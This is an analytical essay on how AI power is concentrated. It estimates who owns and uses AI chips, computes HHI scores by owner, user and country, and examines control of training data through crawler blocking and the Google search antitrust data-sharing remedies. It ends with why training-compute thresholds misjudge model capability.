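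Epoch AI then assigns the chips to buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, without saying how much each one buys. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in early 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3 percent, Amazon for 7.5 percent and Google's parent company for 5.6 percent. Epoch AI checks such estimates against how much the buyers invest. If Meta had accounted for the same share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 as in 2024, the share of Meta's investment that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11 to about 13 percent.

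A share of revenue is also slightly different from a share of chips, because the biggest customers get a discount. If they account for a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, the number of chips they get for each dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If buyers with half the market get a 10 percent discount and the rest pay full price, the average price is 0.95 of the full price, while the discounted buyers pay 0.90. They therefore get about 1.06 times as many chips (0.95 ÷ 0.90) as their spending would buy at the average price, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by up to 6 percent.

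To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them to *H100-equivalents*. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the makers' specifications, but actual performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw compute behind it grew 2.6-fold. A country or company could therefore fall behind in useful capacity while its share of H100-equivalents held steady.

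These inputs are all uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. It reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most of these ranges is about twice the bottom.

Overlapping estimates of how many chips two companies own are easy to misread. If company A owns 20 percent of Nvidia's chips, company B owns 15 percent, and the total is between 10 and 16 million, then A has between 2.0 and 3.2 million chips and B has between 1.5 and 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever the total is, because an error in the total changes both figures by the same proportion.

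### What satellites and permits add

Financial accounts show who paid for chips but much less about where the chips went and when they were switched on. Satellite images can fill part of this gap by showing finished buildings and cooling equipment, and power permits can state how much electricity a site may draw. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence about the capacity of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centers to estimate that the company had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

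Researchers can also check estimates based on company accounts against estimates for individual sites. Epoch AI estimated from its accounts-based model that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. It separately estimated that the data center in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI, had about 250,000 by September. Abilene was Oracle's largest project but not its only one, so it could plausibly account for half of the purchases. If the estimate for Abilene had been 600,000, one of the two estimates would have been wrong.

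A site's power supply is only a rough guide to its compute, however, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that a megawatt supports about 690 H100-equivalents of Hopper chips or about 1,210 of Blackwell chips. An observer who knew a site's electricity supply exactly, but not which chips it used, could therefore be wrong about its compute by three-quarters. The sites that Epoch AI tracks individually also hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, and a few thousand AI chips in an ordinary data center would be hard to identify from satellite images.

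### Who owns the chips

The largest owners are the *hyperscalers*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that the five together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An Epoch AI post on the same data gives lower figures, about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. The share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but it rose in both sets of figures.

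Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. The upper end would raise China's share of the world total of about 20 million from 5 to about 13 percent, still far below the American share. The figure also leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules still allowed in early 2026.

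Ownership is less definite than these percentages suggest. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment at Abilene, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site. OpenAI, which the site is meant to serve, apparently owns none of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and recommends against using its figures to value a company's assets. This informal method is probably the right choice for studying power, since a lender with a claim on the chips has little say over them unless the borrower defaults.

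### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear in a list of owners, because they rent almost everything. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the opposite problem. Their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, but use many of them to rank posts, choose advertisements or, in Google's case, serve outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each developer had for research, training and running its models in December 2025:

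| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were Hoppers, or about 2.3 million if all were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had recently sold, which gives a figure in between. It also allows a 10 percent chance that the disclosed power includes cooling and other overheads, in which case there would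 be fewer chips. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 into chips at market rental prices. The result was 1.64 million, close to the figure from electricity.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. OpenAI may also have had reasons to overstate or understate its rival's size, so Epoch AI widens the uncertainty interval around its estimate.

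Estimates of a developer's computing power also depend on which machines are counted. Epoch AI leaves out the Microsoft machines that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, because OpenAI could not switch them to research. It includes the machines on which Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them. Treating OpenAI and Anthropic the same way could change an estimate by 10 to 25 percent. A measure of power should probably exclude both sets of machines, since a developer that cannot redirect a machine does not control it in any useful sense.

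Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold. If chips take three months to install, perhaps 16 million were running, and the five used 38 percent of the world's working AI compute. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

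### One stock of chips, three answers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of this stock of computing power depends on whether shares are calculated by owner, user or country. The example below uses the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025.

For owners, the example assumes that each hyperscaler's share of working chips equals its share of chips sold. Google has 25 percent. The other four have 46 percent together, which the example splits into 17 for Microsoft, 12 each for Amazon and Meta, and 5 for Oracle. This split is rough but fits Epoch AI's evidence. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, has 5 percent, and SpaceXAI has 3. For users, the example takes the medians in the table above. For countries, it assigns all of an owner's chips to the country where the owner is headquartered. That gives the United States 79 percent from the companies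 just named and China 5. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining 16 percent, so the example assigns half of it to American companies and spreads the other half across many countries. Like Akimitsu's calculation, it leaves out the squared shares of small holders, which makes each result slightly too low.

| Chips counted by | Shares, in percent | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google 25, Microsoft 17, Amazon 12, Meta 12, Oracle 5, CoreWeave 5, SpaceXAI 3 | 1,261 |
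| User | OpenAI 11, Google DeepMind 10, Anthropic 7, Meta Superintelligence Labs 6, SpaceXAI 4 | 322 |
| Country of the owner | United States 87, China 5 | 7,594 |

Against the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, the same chips are unconcentrated, moderately concentrated or almost a monopoly.

The size of the differences comes from squaring the shares. Combining two holders with shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. Counting by country combines all the American owners, so Google and Microsoft contribute 42² = 1,764 together, compared with 25² + 17² = 914 as separate owners. Counting by user mostly splits owners up, because Google and the cloud companies divide their chips among many customers.

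Some assumptions affect the results much more than others. Moving two points from Microsoft to Amazon lowers the owner index by only 12, but the country index would be about 6,270 if none of the unexplained 16 percent were American and about 9,050 if all of it were. The conclusion holds in both cases.

The user index is the most sensitive to assumptions. It treats 62 percent of the chips as if thousands of small users shared them, although Google and Meta use a good part of them for search and advertising. If Google itself used 15 percent of all the chips and Meta 12 percent, the index would rise to 555. If the market is limited to the five frontier developers, OpenAI has 28 percent of the compute, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10, and the index is about 2,200. This last figure is the right one for assessing who could train the next leading model, but a poor guide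 to who could supply a hospital with a chatbot.

Which of the three indices to use depends on whose behavior is being studied. When a developer wants to rent 100,000 chips, the owners can refuse or set the price, so the index of owners is the relevant one. Even then it overstates their freedom, because many of their chips are already committed under long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on such contracts, and an owner that has signed one cannot quickly reassign the chips to another customer. The country index measures what a government could do if it fully used its legal authority. In Dahl's terms, this authority is a base of power, which has no effect until officials use it. The US government, for example, does not ordinarily choose what Google's chips compute.

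### Which country's law applies

Assigning chips to their owner's country is only one possible rule. For example, an American cloud company might buy a chip that Nvidia designed in California, install it in Southeast Asia and rent it to a Chinese firm. The host country can cut off the building's electricity. The United States can regulate the owner, and could have blocked the export. China can give orders to the firm that uses the chip.

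Counting chips by the country that designed them would give the United States an even larger share. China's official stock of Nvidia chips is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of world compute, and most of its other chips come from Huawei. If Chinese designs make up 3 percent of the world stock and American designs the rest, the HHI is about 9,400. But export controls work best before a sale. Once a chip is running abroad, the country that designed it can withhold replacements and perhaps punish the seller, but this is much weaker control than being able to send inspectors.

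Counting compute by location would produce a lower figure. If a quarter of American-owned compute were abroad, spread thinly over many countries, the American share would fall from 87 to about 65 percent and the index to about 4,250. The quarter is an invented figure, because the location of AI chips is much less well documented than their ownership. Epoch AI does not cover location in its ownership data, but notes that American hyperscalers commonly build abroad and that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

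According to Nvidia's accounts, about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to give a country its own computing capacity. Nvidia named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main buyers. The term has no clear definition, and the equipment generally belongs to companies rather than governments. The French government could inspect such a data center in France, but the data center would still depend on an American designer for its next generation of chips.

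Local authorities also have influence over computing power through the electricity supply. Akimitsu cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. About 2,600 gigawatts of planned capacity were in the queue. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity because the obstacle is a queue, not a dominant seller. Yet a utility or regulator that decides who connects next may have more influence over a particular data center than a hyperscaler with a quarter of the world's chips, and an index of market shares would not measure that influence.

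### How fast the figures go out of date

The latest comparable estimates for owners and users are from the end of 2025, and much has changed since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, equal to two-fifths of all the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

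Google does not own all of those TPUs. Broadcom reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic, and Epoch AI expected in April that Anthropic would own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Anthropic used to rent its chips and is now starting to own some. SpaceXAI used to keep its chips for itself and is starting to rent them out. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

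If this continues, the low user index will not last. In a May article, Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. If each had 40 percent, the two alone would bring the user index to at least 3,200. Epoch AI rightly presents this as a naive illustration, because chip factories and investors would have to keep up. Still, the separation between owning and using compute, which makes the market look so open today, may be temporary.

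### Further up the supply chain

An owner of chips depends on the companies that make them, and those depend on others. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for each layer of this supply chain. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
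| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC does 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes leading-edge lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. A competition authority can review a merger between two American cloud companies, but it cannot create a competitor to ASML.

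The general pattern is convincing, but the scores are less comparable than they look in a single column. The figure for model use comes from one day's traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese developers' models handled about 66 percent of that traffic, which is unlikely to resemble the whole market because it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, including a great deal of ordinary storage and computing. Lithography scores 10,000 because Akimitsu defines the market as a type of machine that only one company makes. That definition is reasonable, since no other machine does the job as well, but it determines the score.

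Measured concentration in AI chips also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI processors, which by itself implies an HHI of at least 7,400. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia accounts for about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 65 percent, and Google's TPUs account for most of another 20 percent. Those shares give an HHI of roughly 4,600. Google's chips are easy to leave out of market shares because most never reached the open market, but they are why Google depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

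A more serious problem is that Akimitsu's scores for models, cloud, memory, packaging and lithography use the shares of firms, while the scores for minerals use the shares of countries. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces 99 percent of it. If ten Chinese companies split that output equally, the HHI by firm would be about 980, lower than the score for model use. A buyer could then normally get the ten to compete for its business, and would face a monopoly only if Beijing restricted exports, as it did in 2023.

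Measuring concentration by country instead of by company can also reorder the layers. The memory HHI of 4,174 implies that the two smaller producers have about 21 and 22 percent of the market. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the HHI for memory by country is about 6,600. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 490 for the organizations that released leading AI models in 2025. Chinese organizations released 48 percent of those models and American ones 41 percent, so the HHI by country is about 4,000, a far greater change than for memory. On a chart that used countries throughout, concentration would still rise toward lithography, but much less steeply, because models would no longer have a low score.

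A high score does not measure what a supplier could do with its position. Akimitsu separates a threat to raise the price from a threat to stop supply. A small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, even doubling its price adds only about 0.1 percent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so its producers cannot extract much by charging more, but a factory that needs gallium and cannot get it has to stop. How much leverage a supplier gains in a political dispute by threatening to stop supply depends on how long the buyer can cope without the input.

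The HHI does not account for how long it would take to replace a supplier. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3 percent of the ore within its borders, so its position depends on refineries that other countries could also build. For gallium, Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc plants could produce five times current output if they installed the equipment to recover it. Lithography and gallium have almost the same HHI, but a government cut off from gallium can adapt existing alumina plants, whereas one cut off from ASML has no other supplier of these machines.

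## Who controls data, and why data has no common unit

A website can give its articles to fifty AI developers and still have them, whereas a chip can do only one customer's work at a time. Holding data therefore gives power only if the holder can refuse access and others cannot find a substitute. A search engine's records of what people click on usually meet both conditions, but most public web pages do not.

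### Kinds of data and who holds them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of public text. Anyone can collect such text with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, or download it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Publishers own other collections, such as newspaper archives and scientific journals, and can license the same articles to several developers or to only one. A developer that cannot afford one newspaper's archive can often get the same facts from another's, but a specialized journal may have no substitute.

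A company that runs an online service holds the records of its users' behavior, such as searches, clicks and conversations with chatbots, and a rival can build up its own only by attracting users. Governments hold tax returns, health records, patents and court rulings. Some of these are free to download, but the law bars almost everyone from seeing others, and no company could recreate decades of a national health service's records at any price.

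After the first stage of training, developers train a model further on tasks whose answers a program can check and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They mostly keep this data private, but a competitor can hire its own experts to produce more. Even a small amount can make a large difference. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained on tens of thousands of such examples to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large.

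### Why counting fails

Suppose four organizations hold all the data that matters for AI:

| Holder | Data | Words | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web archive | Public pages, free to copy | 10 trillion | 99% |
| Search engine | Its users' searches and clicks | 100 billion | 1% |
| Publisher | Newspaper articles | 1 billion | 0.01% |
| AI developer | Answers graded by experts | 10 million | 0.0001% |

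The HHI of these shares is about 9,800, which indicates a near-monopoly, even though the archive gives its data away. If nine developers download the archive, ten holders each have about a tenth of all the words, counting every copy, and the HHI drops to about 1,000. The archive still has all its data, and the search engine's records are as hard to get as before.

The value of data also depends on what it is combined with. Medical scans and the matching diagnoses are each of limited use for training a diagnostic model without the other. If different organizations hold them, either one can stop the project by refusing to take part. The diagnoses can therefore give their holder as much power as the scans, even though the scans might take up a thousand times as many bytes.

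More data also brings diminishing returns. Researchers often describe a model's error with a formula of this form:

error = E + B ÷ D^β

Here D is the amount of data, E is the error that would remain however much data the developer added, and B and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error above E. Nine trillion extra words would halve that error for a developer that started with one trillion, but would remove less than a fifth of it for one that started with ten trillion.

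Synthetic data, which a model generates, works well for mathematics and programming, where a program can discard the wrong answers, but it cannot replace data such as a record of what people searched for this morning.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with competing search engines. Google first offered a quarterly file of about 1.5 tebibytes (1.6 trillion bytes) and 30 billion rows (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The marketing news site PPC Land cites an estimate that this left out more than 99 percent of distinct queries but only about 42 percent of the total volume.

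Both percentages can be right, because one counts distinct queries and the other counts searches. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, of which 580 are for "weather" and the other 420 are all different. Removing every query that only one person typed removes 420 of the 421 distinct queries, or 99.8 percent, but only 42 percent of the searches. A small search engine already has data on what people click after typing "weather". It lacks data on the rare queries, which the file leaves out. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports no meaningful uptake of Google's offer.

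Money does not provide a common unit either. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* says Google charged per 1,000 distinct queries and later halved the price for companies with revenue below €50 million, so the price depended partly on who was buying. The Commission now bases the price on Google's extra cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a reasonable return. That price may be fair to competitors, but it does not measure how much influence Google would gain by withholding the data.

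### Websites that block AI crawlers

Websites are placing more restrictions on the use of their public text. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this request, though the major search engines respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training data, tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains, using monthly copies from 2016 to April 2024. The domains came from three widely used collections of training text (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma).

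In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent. For the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. Among news sites in that group, it reached nearly 45 percent. Terms of service were stricter, restricting 45 percent of C4, but most crawlers do not read them.

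These figures count a site as closed if it blocks even one of the crawlers, so they overstate what any single developer has lost. Among C4's most important sites, those that blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9 percent of the tokens, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic and 4.1 percent for Meta. Blocks also don't affect copies a developer made earlier, so a company that crawled the web in 2022 keeps its collection, while a newcomer that obeys robots.txt has to rely on older public archives or pay for data.

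*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that by August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites and 25.2 percent of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler. These percentages count websites and the earlier ones count tokens, so they cannot be compared to measure how fast restrictions grew between the two studies. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that more websites also explicitly allow GPTBot than any other AI crawler, which suggests that many owners are using a crude file to state a bargaining position.

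The sites in Longpre and colleagues' sample closed 9.8 percent of tokens to the Google crawler that collects text for AI, but only 1.0 percent to the one that collects pages for search. A site that blocks the search crawler risks losing its visitors. This dependence is closer to power in Dahl's sense than any count of tokens is, because it leads websites to keep pages open that they might otherwise close.

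Website owners who block AI crawlers can then sell access. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that some news outlets blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one belonging to a company that had a license. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for posts from Reddit, a discussion site. That amount is less than 0.4 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, but more than half of a startup's $100 million annual budget. The price of a license is a poor measure of what the text adds to a model, since the buyer may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit.

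### The search case against Google

The best evidence that one company controls data others need comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues one side of the appeal, but it draws on the trial court's detailed findings. Google received nine times as many daily queries as all its rivals combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

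The comparison with Microsoft mostly restates the two companies' market shares as a length of time. Google had nearly 90 percent of American queries and Microsoft's Bing had 6 percent, about a fifteenth as many, so Bing would have needed a little over 16 years to receive as many queries as Google received in 13 months. The comparison does not show how much worse Bing's results would be with less data.

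The findings about rare queries are more useful for that question. Suppose Google handles 900 million searches a day and Bing 60 million, and one search in 100 million is about a particular valve. Google gets nine of those searches a day, and Bing gets about four a week. Both companies have long had enough examples of common searches, but Google can learn as much about rare ones in a day as Bing can in two weeks.

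In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share data with "Qualified Competitors". They would receive a one-time snapshot of part of Google's search index (its database of web pages) and some of its data on what users search for and select. AI companies with a plan to compete in search can qualify. Mehta rejected Google's argument that the court must calculate how much of its data came from illegal conduct, so the government did not have to prove that amount.

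The remedy has moved slowly. In May 2026, *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) put the earliest date for access at late fall 2026 or early winter 2027. The government first has to set security standards and approve each recipient. That month, Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal because sharing was too far away for anyone to judge the harm (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google has since told the court that the government's proposed measures go beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked for oral arguments as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

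The European Commission went further in July 2026 by specifying which data Google must share, how to anonymize it and what Google may charge for it. Companies whose chatbots offer search can apply for the data, but they may not use it to train general-purpose models. Google has until January 2027 to finalize its prices. It has challenged the decision and asked an EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

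Even this more detailed order depends on figures that only Google has. Recipients must pass independent audits, but DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, asks who will check what Google reports about its costs and filters (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) objects from the other side, arguing that the Commission should require evidence that each field of data would materially improve competitors' results. That request seems reasonable, and a competitor could provide this evidence by training its ranking system with and without the field.

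### Does user data give a self-reinforcing lead?

Mehta described a feedback loop in which more users provide more data, which improves the results and attracts more users. Advertising revenue from those users then pays for the next default contract. Such a loop need not produce an ever-growing lead. Let *e* be the percentage gain in users, and so in new data, that follows from 1 percent more data. As long as *e* is below 1, the loop settles at:

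final lead = initial lead ÷ (1 − e)

If *e* is 0.2, an engine that starts with 10 percent more data gains another 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and ends up 12.5 percent ahead. If *e* is 0.9, it ends up about 100 percent ahead, and at 1 or more the lead has no limit. The argument therefore depends on the size of *e*, which the findings in the government's brief do not give. The court did find that small search engines improve the most from a little extra data. Losing data therefore hurts them badly, as the government argues, but the leader gains the least from extra data, which weakens the loop for the leader.

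Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and an AI-based ranking model, and could answer 60 percent of queries without help from another search engine. It still closed within four years, partly because it could not get the efficient distribution that default placement provides. More data would probably have helped it answer the other 40 percent of queries, but would not have solved its distribution problem.

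The case for a self-reinforcing lead looks much weaker for general-purpose AI models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it had no search engine or social network, while Google had more records of searches than anyone. Anthropic began without a consumer product and became one of the leading developers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1 by relying heavily on problems with checkable answers, which don't require data from users.

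User data may still have helped these newcomers indirectly. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If so, DeepSeek benefited from whatever OpenAI had learned from its customers without having access to their conversations. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, most of the requests used to train the model that scored answers came from customers. But the training set had only about 33,000 requests, and a well-funded competitor could have paid people to write that many.

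User records could become more valuable as AI systems take on longer jobs. A log of an accountant correcting an AI agent over three days contains information that is hard to find on the web and expensive to commission. A developer with millions of such logs might gain a lead like the one Google has in rare searches. The lead would be largest in work where software can't check the answers, because a competitor could not easily replace the logs with synthetic exercises.

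## What AI systems can do, and why outsiders misjudge it

Two developers with the same chips and the same data can still end up with models of very different *capability*, meaning what an AI system can do when it has enough computing power, tools and effort behind it. Much of the difference comes from algorithms, the methods that turn computation into a trained model. Researchers combine chips and algorithms in a quantity called *effective compute*:

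effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the computation, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The developer gains as much as if it had doubled its chips.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with 300,000 chips and methods one year ahead of a rival's has as much effective compute as that rival would have with 1.8 million. A developer with k times fewer chips draws level if its methods are ahead by:

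lead in years = ln k ÷ ln 6

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, a gap SpaceXAI could have closed with methods seven months ahead of OpenAI's. American companies owned roughly 17 times as much compute as Chinese companies, which is equivalent to a 19-month lead in methods. Both estimates depend heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. With the threefold yearly gain that Korinek and McKelvey use, they rise to 11 months and more than two and a half years.

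A single multiplier also hides differences between large and small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small developer that copied this design from a leader would gain little.

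### Why training thresholds miss capable models

Regulators cannot observe algorithmic efficiency, so several laws use the number of operations in a training run as a guide to capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year were below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

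A training run of 10^26 operations is small relative to the computing capacity of large developers. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could complete such a run in about two and a half days. China's official stock of Nvidia chips could do it in about a week. A chip count is therefore weak evidence of which models a developer has trained. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and generating training data.

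The disclosure worried people who want international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed. Another replied that the claim was only about "most" models, so the largest could have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the most dangerous capabilities may still need that much. Both points seem right, but if efficiency keeps improving, those capabilities will eventually need less computation.

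In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explained why training compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers have since relied more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good answers. OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute for the reasoning training that turned it into o1, yet the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent.

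Distillation creates another gap between a model's counted training compute and its ability. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses 10^25 to train a small one on its outputs. Most rules count only the 10^25 for the small model, although much of its ability comes from the large model's training. A model can also solve more problems, with no extra training, when it can run code and search the web.

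Epoch AI nevertheless defended thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, and an auditor can check afterwards. Kaplan's account weakens even this defense, since a threshold that misses several of the best models selects poorly. Anthropic has argued since June for a tenfold cut in the threshold, to 10^25, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, that would offset only about 15 months of progress.

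### Pretraining loss and the argument over limits

Companies can also measure what a model has learned from its training. After each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pretraining loss* measures how well those probabilities fit a text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is 0.92. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is about 2.5, so the model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

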